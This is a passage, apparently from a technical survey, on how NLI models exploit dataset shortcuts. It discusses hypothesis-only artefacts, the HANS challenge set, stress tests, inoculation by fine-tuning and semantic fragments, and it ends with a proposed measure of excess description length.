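Apart from the small constant $\epsilon$, an example's weight is one divided by the probability BERT gave to its label. A probability of 90% gives a weight of 1.1, and a probability of 10% gives a weight of 10. The constant keeps the weight from becoming very large when the probability is close to zero. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, a hypothesis-only model trained on the weighted SNLI data did barely better than chance.

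When Zhang and colleagues trained DIIN with these weights, its accuracy fell from 93.5% to 80.7% on Easy pairs but rose slightly on Hard pairs, from 73.8% to 75.4%, which shrank the gap from about 20 points to about 5. If the weighting had simply made DIIN a worse model, accuracy should have fallen on the Hard pairs too. On MNLI, accuracy fell on both, by 4 points on Hard pairs and 14 on Easy pairs.

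Liu and colleagues defined the groups more strictly. In their Easy pairs, every strong pattern in the hypothesis points to the correct label, and in their Hard pairs every one points to a wrong label. Instead of weighting training examples, they deleted all those in SNLI that contained a pattern that went with one label more than 70% of the time, which left 44% of the data. ESIM then scored 88.2% on Easy pairs and 68.8% on Hard ones. After training on a random sample of the same size, it scored 97.2% and 64.2%. The patterns had therefore raised ESIM's accuracy by about 9 points on Easy pairs and lowered it by about 5 on Hard ones.

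These experiments are much better evidence of reliance than the original split, but they leave part of the difference unexplained. Even after the deletions, ESIM was 19 points worse on Liu and colleagues' Hard pairs, either because weaker clues survived the filter, because the pairs are harder, or both.

### Do the models still read the premise?

Srikanth and Rudinger argued that researchers had been too quick to dismiss models trained on SNLI. They kept the hypothesis of a test pair and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one pair, the premise describes a little girl walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert. In the rewritten premise, the ox is carrying her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis now follows.

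They chose pairs that were likely to contain clues because either a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple bag-of-words model had labelled them correctly. One of the two researchers rewrote the premises, and the other labelled the new pairs without seeing the intended labels. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.78. The new set had 50 pairs for each of the six possible changes of label. The table shows how accurately a RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI pairs labelled the new pairs.

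| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

A model that used only the hypothesis would give its old answer and get almost all of these edited examples wrong. A bag-of-words model that saw both sentences scored 16%. RoBERTa was clearly using the premise. It scored about 75% on 300 similar edits for a related task, in which a further sentence makes a neutral hypothesis more or less likely. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs". They say a high baseline score means that a full model might not be using the premise, and that further tests are needed to find out.

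The paper's title goes further than its results. RoBERTa's accuracy averaged 73% on the rewritten SNLI pairs, against 91% on the ordinary test set. Some of that loss may come from the premises, which are sometimes odd, and the study had no comparison group of rewritten pairs without clues. But the 42% accuracy on pairs changed from neutral to entailment is hard to dismiss, because the new premise supplied the detail that had made the hypothesis neutral. A model can be swayed by the clues even if it also reads the premise.

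In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion using an automatic test that replaced the premise with one drawn at random from the same dataset. Two unrelated sentences should be neutral, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" for the original pair should change its answer. Twelve models fine-tuned on MNLI changed between 47% and 82% of these answers. The smaller version of BERT changed 75% and the larger version 64%.

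Models fine-tuned on RTE, a small dataset from the competitions that PASCAL started, changed 97% to 100% of their answers. RTE has weaker clues than MNLI. The best hypothesis-only model beat the majority baseline by 10.5 points on RTE and by 26 on MNLI. The two datasets are not quite comparable, because RTE has only two labels and a model only has to switch to "not entailed". On other tasks, models did not always rely on strong clues. In reading comprehension, models often did well when given only part of the input, but models trained on the full input changed their answers more than 95% of the time when Elazar and colleagues swapped part of it.

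Elazar and colleagues checked 50 of the random MNLI pairs by hand and found that the answer should have changed in all of them. They left out SNLI because only 70% of its random pairs were neutral. Many of its captions are about a man or a woman, so two unrelated sentences often seem to describe the same person and contradict each other. They also point out that a model could pass the test easily just by judging how many words the sentences share, since unrelated sentences share very few.

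Ignatev and colleagues replaced every SNLI premise with "Something is happening". RoBERTa still produced the original label for 51.4% of the Easy pairs and 28.1% of the Hard ones, so many of its answers could only have come from the hypothesis. The model may behave differently when the premise is informative, however, and a sentence so unlike a photo caption may itself cause unusual behaviour.

These results are compatible if the model makes an initial prediction from the hypothesis, which a relevant premise can change. Srikanth and Rudinger's premises strongly support a new label, and the model usually predicts it. A random premise gives no evidence for or against the initial prediction, so the model keeps it more often. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, and they used different datasets.

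### Shortcuts that need both sentences

So far the clues have all been in the hypothesis. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a dataset can be free of such clues and still be trivial to solve. They added a code word to each sentence of an SNLI pair. For example, if the premise has code word A, the label is entailment when the hypothesis has B, neutral when it has D, and contradiction when it has F. If the premise has C, B means contradiction. Neither code word reveals the label alone, so the code words don't help a model given only one sentence. A model given both can label every pair correctly without understanding either sentence.

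To look for something similar in real data, Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. That gain equals 15% of the pairs the hypothesis-only version got wrong, the ones that would count as Hard. In one such pair, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". A person could not tell from this that the label is contradiction, but the training data contain many captions about children smiling at a camera, paired with hypotheses in which a child is crying.

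A model can therefore score well on Hard pairs and still rely on shortcuts. Word overlap may be another shortcut that works on these pairs. Ignatev and colleagues tried a crude method that labels each hypothesis by how much of its wording matches the premise, and it got 44.6% of their Hard pairs right and 39.1% of the Easy ones. With under 300 pairs in each group, that difference could be due to chance. A more thorough test of word overlap does not depend on dividing up an existing dataset.

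### HANS and its three heuristics

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models judge entailment by checking whether the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. This shortcut often gives the right answer, as with "The judge was paid by the actor", which entails "The actor paid the judge". They described three versions of the shortcut and built a challenge set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), on which each version is wrong half of the time.

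| Heuristic | The premise supposedly entails | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

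The heuristics are nested, because a complete grammatical unit of the premise is also an unbroken run of its words, and any such run contains only words from the premise.

McCoy and colleagues had good reason to expect models to learn these rules, because MNLI's training data mostly support them. Each row below also counts the examples in the rows beneath it.

| Heuristic | MNLI training pairs that support it | MNLI training pairs that contradict it | Share in support |
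|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Even the 261 exceptions may do little to stop a model from learning the shortcut. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model can classify these correctly by learning one more shortcut, that a negation missing from the hypothesis means contradiction, and still use the overlap rule for everything else.

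The imbalance probably arose because crowd workers often shortened the premise to get an entailment. In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, and MNLI showed a similar trend. But MNLI has only 2,419 pairs with complete overlap, about 0.6% of its training data, so a model could get every one of them wrong with hardly any effect on its overall accuracy.

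#### How McCoy and colleagues built the test

HANS has 30,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 templates. Each heuristic has five templates for which it gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one. One template for the subsequence heuristic pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran".

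Using templates, McCoy and colleagues could rule out other explanations for a wrong answer. They chose nouns that could plausibly do, or undergo, the action of any verb they were paired with. This excluded hypotheses such as "The book read the student", which a model could reject as absurd without looking at the premise. Where a template required a verb in a particular construction, such as "believed" followed by a whole clause, they used only verbs that appear in that construction at least 50 times in MNLI. No pair meant for a broader heuristic also falls under a narrower one.

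HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. For example, if the premise is "The actor was helped by the judge", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" could be neutral, since the actor may have helped the judge too. But a reader would normally infer that only the judge helped, which makes the hypothesis closer to a contradiction. Models trained on MNLI choose among three labels, so McCoy and colleagues counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. They also tried adding the two probabilities together, and merging the two labels before training, but neither made much difference.

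With two equally common labels, a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. An overall score near 50% could mean random guessing or complete reliance on the heuristics. Distinguishing the two requires separate accuracies for each label, because random guessing would give about 50% on both, while the heuristics would give 100% on "entailment" and 0% on the other label.

#### What the models did

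McCoy and colleagues tested DA, ESIM, BERT and a fourth model, SPINN, which builds a sentence's meaning by following its grammatical structure. MNLI was the only source of NLI training examples for all four.

| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, entailment (range over heuristics) | Non-entailment: lexical overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
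| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The models answered "entailment" almost every time, whether or not it was correct. Later results with BERT are similar. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of ways to discover shortcuts automatically, reports 84.6% accuracy on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS as a whole, and 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, though the last figure varies greatly between training runs. Ignatev and colleagues wrote 200 pairs, with premises such as "The girl who greets the dog laughs" and the hypotheses "The girl laughs" and "The dog laughs". RoBERTa scored 65.5%, where guessing would get 50%.

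BERT's accuracy varied widely between templates, which its averages don't show. It correctly rejected 39% of the non-entailed conjunctions, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" followed by "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0% on passives and on hypotheses that swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer called the judge".

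The 39% is less impressive given that BERT also wrongly rejected 23% of the hypotheses in the matching template, where the hypothesis does follow. For example, "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" entails "The secretaries saw the actors." BERT was less likely to accept any sentence with a conjunction, and it was only slightly better at distinguishing valid hypotheses from invalid ones. Its performance with words such as "if" and "unless" looks more like understanding. It rejected half of the hypotheses that turned an "unless" clause into a fact, and accepted practically all of those based on a "because" clause, which do follow. Yet it never rejected a hypothesis taken from the other half of an "unless" sentence, which is also only conditional.

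#### Is HANS simply too hard?

Some HANS sentences are awkward, so McCoy and colleagues also gave them to people. Three linguists unfamiliar with the project averaged 97%, which indicates that the labels are sound. Ninety-five Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 others who had failed at least one of ten very simple control questions. Nangia and Bowman had measured 92% on MNLI examples in the same population, so the HANS pairs are harder than ordinary ones.

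The workers' errors were evenly spread, with 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed ones answered correctly. If they had relied on word overlap, they would have done much better on the entailed pairs, as the models did. So the difficulty of the sentences can explain why a reader makes mistakes, but not why nearly all of BERT's mistakes are non-entailed pairs labeled as entailed. These figures are averages over 30 templates, and people could still rely on word overlap in some of them. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said that Jerry had played the violin.

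HANS scores alone can't show that a model relies on word overlap, because every pair in the set has complete overlap, leaving no pairs with less overlap for comparison. A model that answered "entailment" to any short, slightly stilted sentence about lawyers and actors would get the same scores as one that relied on overlap. McCoy and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with the heuristics. Other evidence makes overlap the likelier explanation. McCoy and colleagues cite a study by Naik and colleagues that also found signs that models rely on overlap, after adding "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses, which reduces overlap without changing the label.

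### Training data or architecture?

A model may fail on HANS because MNLI lacks the examples it needs to learn the right rule, or because its design prevents it from learning that rule. DA's design is clearly part of the problem, since it ignores word order.

The other models can take word order into account, and McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the data for their failures. Their best evidence is that BERT scored 0% on swapped subjects and objects. Yoav Goldberg had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling the subject from the object. Fine-tuning on MNLI is brief compared with BERT's earlier training, so it is unlikely to have erased that knowledge. More probably, nothing in MNLI made clear that the distinction matters for inference.

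The data cannot be the whole explanation either, because SPINN was trained on the same MNLI pairs as ESIM and did somewhat better on two of the three heuristics, scoring 6% against 2% for subsequences and 11% against 1% for constituents. However, SPINN was less accurate on the entailed pairs. In the subsequence pairs, the hypothesis is never a grammatical unit of the premise, so a model that works with grammatical units, as SPINN does, should be less likely to treat it as one. BERT's advantage is weaker evidence about architecture, because BERT was also pretrained on a huge amount of ordinary text.

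The training method matters too. The *UNMASK* study fine-tuned BERT on MNLI using product of experts, which combines the model's prediction with that of a simple classifier built on suspected shortcuts. When that classifier already gives the right answer, the model gains little by learning the same shortcut. Accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, again with wide variation between runs, while accuracy on MNLI fell by less than a point. The architecture and the MNLI examples were the same, so BERT could learn more from MNLI than it had through ordinary fine-tuning.

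McCoy and colleagues also added HANS-like examples to MNLI before training. BERT and ESIM then got nearly all of HANS right, while DA still failed where word order was essential. BERT and ESIM were therefore capable of giving the right answers all along, though a model could also reach such a score by memorising the 30 templates.

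## How is fine-tuning on part of a challenge set used as a test?

Adding HANS-like examples to MNLI, as McCoy and colleagues did, means training each model again from the start. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, devised a cheaper test along the same lines, which takes a finished model and trains it a little further on challenge data. (Nelson Liu, the first of the three, is not the Liu who led the *HypoNLI* study.)

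A model can fail a challenge set because of a dataset weakness, which is a gap in the original training data, or a model weakness, which is an inability of this type of model to handle the phenomenon. More varied data would fix a dataset weakness, but a model weakness calls for a different model. Both can be present at once.

The name *inoculation* comes from medicine. The model is the patient, and the challenge examples are a small dose of a pathogen. A failure that fine-tuning can fix has different implications from one it can't, just as a treatable disease does from an untreatable one. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses the word for an unrelated technique, which elicits an unwanted trait during training to suppress it later.

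### The procedure

1. Train a model on the original dataset, such as MNLI.
2. Measure its accuracy on the original test set and on the challenge test set. The difference is the performance gap.
3. Continue training on a small sample of other examples from the challenge set, and on nothing else.
4. Stop when accuracy on the original development set has not improved for five epochs, meaning five full passes through the sample.
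5. Measure accuracy on both test sets again.

Liu and colleagues repeated this with samples of different sizes, up to 1,000 examples. Each larger sample included the smaller ones, so the 5 examples in a small sample were also in the sample of 100, and those 100 were in the sample of 1,000. This makes the scores easier to compare. They used the original development set to decide when to stop fine-tuning, which avoided using up more challenge examples and showed whether the model was forgetting its original task.

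The share of the gap that closes is the rise in the challenge score divided by the original gap:

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}}}{O_{\text{before}}-C_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $C$ is accuracy on the challenge test set and $O$ is accuracy on the original one. Suppose a model scores 80% on the original test and 50% on the challenge test, and fine-tuning raises the challenge score to 74%. The gap was 30 points and the score rose by 24, so fine-tuning closed 80% of the gap. The formula doesn't include the original score after fine-tuning. If that score fell from 80% to 60%, the share of the gap closed would still be 80%, so papers have to report both scores.

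### Three outcomes

In what Liu and colleagues call Outcome 1, the model stays accurate on the original test after fine-tuning and does about as well on the challenge test. They take this as a sign of a dataset weakness. A few examples were enough for the model to adapt, so the original training data probably lacked variety.

In Outcome 2, neither score changes. "Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" takes this as a sign of a model weakness, since the model could not adapt even after seeing examples of the challenge.

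In Outcome 3, accuracy on the original test falls, whether or not the challenge score rises. Liu and colleagues are less sure how to interpret this. They suggest that the challenge data conflict with the original data, for example because the labels occur in different proportions or because one dataset has artefacts that the other lacks. Results can also fall between the three outcomes.

Outcome 1 is more conclusive than outcome 2. It shows that the model can learn to do well on that test set, while outcome 2 shows only that the model did not learn to do so from this many examples with these training settings. It might have learned with more data.

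### The stress tests

Liu and colleagues mainly used challenge sets from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018). Naik and colleagues had read 100 errors that a strong MNLI model built by Nie and Bansal made on the matched development set, and sorted them by probable cause. They attributed 29% to word overlap, 13% to negation, 4% to numbers, 3% to a premise much longer than the hypothesis, and 3% to bad grammar or spelling. They found no obvious cause for another 26%. They then wrote programs to produce thousands of examples of the problems that seemed easiest to automate.

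| Test | How the program makes a pair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | The country's history has been turbulent and true is true. |
| Negation | adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true. |
| Length mismatch | adds "and true is true" to the premise five times | Then he ran and true is true and true is true … |
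| Spelling errors | swaps two neighbouring letters in one word of the hypothesis, or replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard | I saw Tipper with him at teh movie. |
| Numerical reasoning | changes or qualifies a number in a sentence from an algebra problem | "Adam spent 1/6 of his lifetime in adolescence" contradicts "Adam spent less than 1/6 of his lifetime in adolescence". |

The first three tests add a statement that is always true to a sentence. This doesn't change what the sentence entails or contradicts, so each pair keeps its MNLI label. The sentences sound odd, but annotators still agreed with the label on 91% of the word overlap pairs and 85% of the length mismatch pairs they checked, which is close to the agreement on ordinary MNLI pairs.

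The numerical test has 7,596 new pairs. The program creates an entailed hypothesis by changing a number and adding "more than" or "less than" as appropriate, so that 350 pounds of cement becomes "less than 750 pounds". Swapping the two sentences of an entailed pair gives a neutral one. Annotators considered 98% of a sample trivial for a human.

A sixth test replaces a word with its antonym, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". Every pair is a contradiction, so a model could get a perfect score after fine-tuning by always predicting "contradiction". Liu and colleagues left this test out because their method needs a reasonably even mix of labels.

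The name of a test does not reliably indicate which errors models make on it. Naik and colleagues designed the negation test to show that words such as "not" push models towards "contradiction", as the artefacts in MNLI would suggest. Accuracy fell by an average of 23 points across the six models they tested, but the models did not wrongly answer "contradiction" more often. They wrongly answered "neutral" more often, as they did on the word overlap test. Naik and colleagues suspect that the extra words made the two sentences look less alike. If so, the word overlap and negation tests partly expose the same problem.

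### What fine-tuning did to the stress test scores

Liu and colleagues trained ESIM and DA on MNLI and then fine-tuned them on samples from each test. The last column of the table shows the results for ESIM. The other columns show the accuracy of three models without this fine-tuning, on MNLI's matched development pairs and the stress tests. The first model is a BiLSTM, a simple recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions. The figures come from *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020), which ran the tests on newer models.

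| Test | BiLSTM | BERT | RoBERTa | Effect of fine-tuning ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MNLI | 70.2% | 86.0% | 90.0% | – |
| Word overlap | 57.0% | 61.2% | 64.3% | over 90% of the gap closes with 100 examples |
| Negation | 51.4% | 57.3% | 59.0% | over 90% of the gap closes with 100 examples |
| Spelling errors | 65.0% | 79.5% | 85.3% | little change |
| Length mismatch | 49.7% | 83.7% | 87.5% | little change, but the gap was only 2.5 points |
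| Numerical reasoning | 31.3% | 56.8% | 64.9% | the whole gap closes with 100 examples, but MNLI accuracy falls |

#### Word overlap and negation

ESIM stayed accurate on MNLI after fine-tuning on examples from these two tests, so this is a clear case of Outcome 1. DA's results were similar. A hundred examples is less than 0.03% of MNLI's training set. Liu and colleagues conclude that the tests expose easily filled gaps in MNLI rather than an inability to capture meaning.

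That is convincing for the added phrases, but an earlier experiment by Naik and colleagues suggests that a model may learn very little else. They added a second copy of every MNLI training pair with "and false is not true" attached, and retrained the BiLSTM. Its score on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, almost as high as on ordinary MNLI pairs. When they changed the phrase to "and green is not red", it scored 49.0%. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tests large language models on a newer version that uses six tautologies at random, including "and no square is a circle", which makes it harder to pass by ignoring one familiar phrase.

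#### Spelling errors and length mismatch

Fine-tuning barely changed either model's scores on these tests and didn't affect MNLI accuracy, so Liu and colleagues classify both as Outcome 2. ESIM normally processes whole words, and a misspelled word may be new to it, so they also trained a version that processes individual letters. Its results followed a similar trend, from which they infer that the weakness goes beyond how ESIM represents words.

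This is weaker evidence that a model is limited than the first two tests are that the data has a gap. On length mismatch, ESIM had only 2.5 points to recover, so a one-point change would have been 40% of the gap. In the spelling test, misspellings differ from word to word, unlike the added tautology, which is the same in every example. The 1,000 fine-tuning examples can therefore cover only a few misspellings, and ESIM might have done better with 100,000.

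#### Numerical reasoning

ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and DA with 750, but both became substantially less accurate on MNLI. Liu and colleagues doubt that a model could learn arithmetic from so few examples, and found three simple rules that label most of the test correctly.

A similar pattern appeared outside NLI, on a reading comprehension challenge set that adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. After fine-tuning on 400 challenge examples, the BiDAF model closed more than 60% of the gap between its scores on the original and challenge tests, but its performance on the original test dropped by 7%. It may just have learned to ignore the last sentence.

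#### Changing the model and keeping the data

The newer models provide a separate check on these interpretations. A better model trained on MNLI should still fail if the failure comes from a gap in that dataset, but may succeed if it comes from the earlier model.

The results for word overlap and negation fit the first description. RoBERTa is 20 points more accurate than the BiLSTM on MNLI, but it loses 26 points on word overlap and 31 on negation, compared with 13 and 19 for the BiLSTM. Length mismatch fits the second description, because the BiLSTM loses 20 points while BERT and RoBERTa lose only two or three. The spelling results are less clear, since RoBERTa and the BiLSTM each lose 5 points and Nie and Bansal's model loses 23. BERT and RoBERTa also had the benefit of pretraining, which complicates the comparison with the other models.

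Aspillaga and colleagues also found that low word overlap may not be what confuses these newer models. The accuracy of XLNet, another large pretrained model, fell 18 points when the hypothesis ended with a single "and true is true". When they repeated the phrase up to five times, accuracy recovered almost to its original level, even though each repetition made the premise and hypothesis less alike.

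### Lossless inoculation

The result of fine-tuning depends on its settings, especially the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. Settings that change the parameters a lot can fit the model to the challenge examples but erase much of what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Outcome 3 may therefore be due partly to the researcher's choice of settings, particularly if the researcher, like Liu and colleagues, reports results for the learning rate with the best challenge score.

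Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, proposed a variation they call lossless inoculation. For each number of fine-tuning examples $k$, they trained several versions of a model, $M_1$ to $M_J$, with different settings. They then kept the version with the highest average of its scores on the new task and the original one:

$$M^{*}_{k}=\underset{M\in\{M_1,\dots,M_J\}}{\arg\max}\ \frac{S_{\text{new}}(M)+S_{\text{orig}}(M)}{2}$$

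Suppose one version scores 99% on the challenge set and 60% on the original test, and another scores 94% and 83%. The averages are 79.5% and 88.5%, so this rule picks the second version, while a rule based on the challenge score alone would pick the first. The aim is "lossless" fine-tuning, but the rule doesn't guarantee it, since it would still pick a version that gains ten points on one test and loses nine on the other.

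#### The eight fragments

Richardson and colleagues tried this on what they call semantic fragments, which are small artificial portions of English whose logic is fully specified. A program generates the sentences and derives the correct labels from the rules. Six fragments test elementary logic. The other two, one simple and one hard, test monotonicity, which concerns the effect of replacing a word with a more general or more specific term.

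| Fragment | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Dave has only visited Israel. | Dave didn't visit Russia. | entailment |
| Boolean | Dustin only visited Portugal and Spain. | James didn't visit Spain. | neutral |
| Quantifier | Someone visited every person. | A person visited Mark. | entailment |
| Counting | Nellie has visited (a list of over ten names). | Nellie has visited more than 10 people. | entailment |
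| Conditional | Dave visited Israel, and if Dave visited Israel then Bill visited Russia. | Bill didn't visit Russia. | contradiction |
| Comparative | John is taller than Gordon and Erik, and Mitchell is as tall as John. | Erik is taller than Gordon. | neutral |
| Monotonicity | All dogs danced. | All mammals danced. | neutral |

Each logic fragment had 3,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. Both sets used the same templates, but the people and places in the test examples never appeared in training, so a model could not pass by memorising facts about them. Richardson and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, ESIM and DA on between 50 and 3,000 examples of each fragment, with these average results.

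| Model | Logic before | Logic after | Monotonicity before | Monotonicity after | Change on MNLI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.3% | 98.0% | 62.8% | 97.8% | −1.3 |
| ESIM | 44.3% | 86.4% | 62.8% | 96.5% | −5.9 |
| DA | 42.1% | 71.7% | 48.4% | 93.5% | −6.7 |

The "before" scores for ESIM and DA come from versions trained on SNLI, so those rows are only roughly comparable. The fragments also contain some clues to the correct label. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on them scored 49.3% on logic and 56.7% on monotonicity, compared with about 34% for always choosing the most common label. These clues are far too weak to explain BERT's final scores, but the classifier's results show how poor BERT's initial scores were.

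BERT's results are close to Outcome 1. It learned the fragments in a few minutes of extra training and lost very little accuracy on MNLI when Richardson and colleagues searched carefully for good settings. With worse settings, the models often forgot their original task.

The comparative fragment gave the best evidence of a model weakness. DA never mastered it. Richardson and colleagues point out that DA ignores word order, which determines who is taller than whom, so there is reason to expect this failure independent of the fine-tuning result. ESIM learned comparatives but lost a lot of accuracy on its original benchmark.

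They also trained models on the fragments alone, without SNLI or MNLI. These models learned nearly all the fragments, with counting the hardest, but scored below chance on the ordinary benchmarks. Learning a narrow set of patterns is evidently easy for these models, but learning it while also doing well on the ordinary benchmarks is harder.

#### One challenge set, two outcomes

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used the same rule of picking the best average. They built a challenge set from SNLI sentences by replacing one noun with a more general or more specific one. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers". Without "not", the inference would run in the opposite direction. They fine-tuned four SNLI models on some of the negated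 pairs and tested them on others with different replaced words.

| Model | SNLI before | SNLI after | Negated pairs before | Negated pairs after | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW, a bag-of-words model | 78.9% | 65.9% | 22.9% | 95.5% | 130% |
| BiLSTM | 81.6% | 74.6% | 37.9% | 93.5% | 127% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 56.9% | 39.4% | 96.2% | 117% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 90.5% | 2.2% | 90.0% | 99% |

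BERT initially scored 2.2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels. It scored 94.4% on similar pairs without negation, so it was almost certainly ignoring "not" in the negated sentences.

BERT closed the smallest share of the gap, but it was the only one of the four models that was still good at SNLI afterwards. The table also casts doubt on explaining Outcome 3 as a conflict between two datasets. All four models had the same challenge and SNLI data, and BERT fitted both, so ESIM's loss of 31 points must be at least partly due to ESIM or to how it responds to fine-tuning.

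### When the original score falls

However, a large pretrained model does not always keep its accuracy on the original test. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) studied a version of NLI in which the premise is a table of facts from Wikipedia, such as the release date, length and producer of the album *Breakfast in America*. They trained RoBERTa on this task and tested it on two kinds of edited example. In the first, they edited the hypothesis, for instance by inserting "not" into a claim about when the album came out. In the second, they edited the table so that it no longer matched reality, and the model had to use the table instead of anything it had learned in training.

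They then fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 300 edited examples. The table shows its accuracy on the main original test set and on edited examples whose correct label had changed.

| Fine-tuning examples | Edited hypotheses: original test | Edited hypotheses: challenge | Edited tables: original test | Edited tables: challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 51.5% | 74.9% | 44.0% |
| 100 | 67.4% | 57.9% | 69.7% | 50.4% |
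| 200 | 67.3% | 57.5% | 69.9% | 50.6% |
| 300 | 67.2% | 57.5% | 67.3% | 52.1% |

The challenge scores rose by 6 to 8 points and the original scores fell by 5 to 8. Accuracy also fell on two other original test sets, one with trickier wording and one with unfamiliar topics. Gupta and colleagues classify both experiments as Outcome 3. They suspect that RoBERTa relied on artefacts in the original data that don't work on the edited examples, and they call for better models or training methods. They chose the learning rate by accuracy on the development set, so the losses don't come from choosing it to raise challenge scores.

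The mix of labels may explain part of these losses. Gupta and colleagues had edited only entailed and contradicted pairs, because neutral ones were harder to edit reliably, so the fine-tuning examples apparently included no neutral pairs. In the first experiment, fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered accuracy on a sample of original entailed and contradicted pairs by less than a point, from 68.9% to 68.1%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by more than 7 points, so most of that loss was probably on neutral pairs. A model fine-tuned for a while without neutral pairs may stop predicting that label. Liu and colleagues warned about this kind of imbalance. It can't explain all of the loss, because in the second experiment accuracy on the other two labels fell by 6 points as well.

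The neutral label also caused problems in sentiment analysis, where a model judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. *DynaSent* (2020) describes a new dataset for this task. Fine-tuning an existing model on increasingly large samples of the new data steadily improved its scores on that data but drastically reduced them on the three original development sets, with most of the problems in the neutral category. A model trained from scratch seemed less affected.

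### Did the model already have the ability?

Outcome 1 is most informative when very few examples are enough, because strong models pass almost any narrow test after fine-tuning on many. ScoNe is a challenge set about which part of a sentence a negation applies to. In *ScoNe* (2023), Jingyuan Selena She and Samuel Bowman report that RoBERTa and a related model solve it after fine-tuning on many examples. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) confirms this, with the larger version of RoBERTa scoring 97.5% to 100% on ScoNe's six parts. Scores that high leave almost no room for comparing models, so that study fine-tuned on SNLI instead and used ScoNe only for testing.

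Even when a model succeeds quickly, Outcome 1 shows only that this type of model can learn the task, not that the particular model had already learned it from its original NLI data. Geiger and colleagues also trained ESIM and BERT on the negated pairs without any SNLI training, and the models scored 98.0% and 96.7%. Without pretraining on ordinary text as well, the scores fell to 35.5% and 62.3%. The models needed pretraining to learn how words such as "plants" and "flowers" are related, but they could learn the effect of "not" from the challenge examples alone.

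Researchers on large language models now discuss this as the difference between eliciting an ability and teaching one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that accuracy cannot separate the two, because it can start at the same level and rise in both cases. They propose to measure how much information the model absorbs:

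$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i-n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Each $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on training example $i$ just before it trains on that example. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. $L_{\text{test}}$ is the trained model's average loss on new examples from the same source. If the losses on 100 training examples add up to 40 bits and $L_{\text{test}}$ is 0.1 bits, the excess description length is 40 − 100 × 0.1 = 30 bits.

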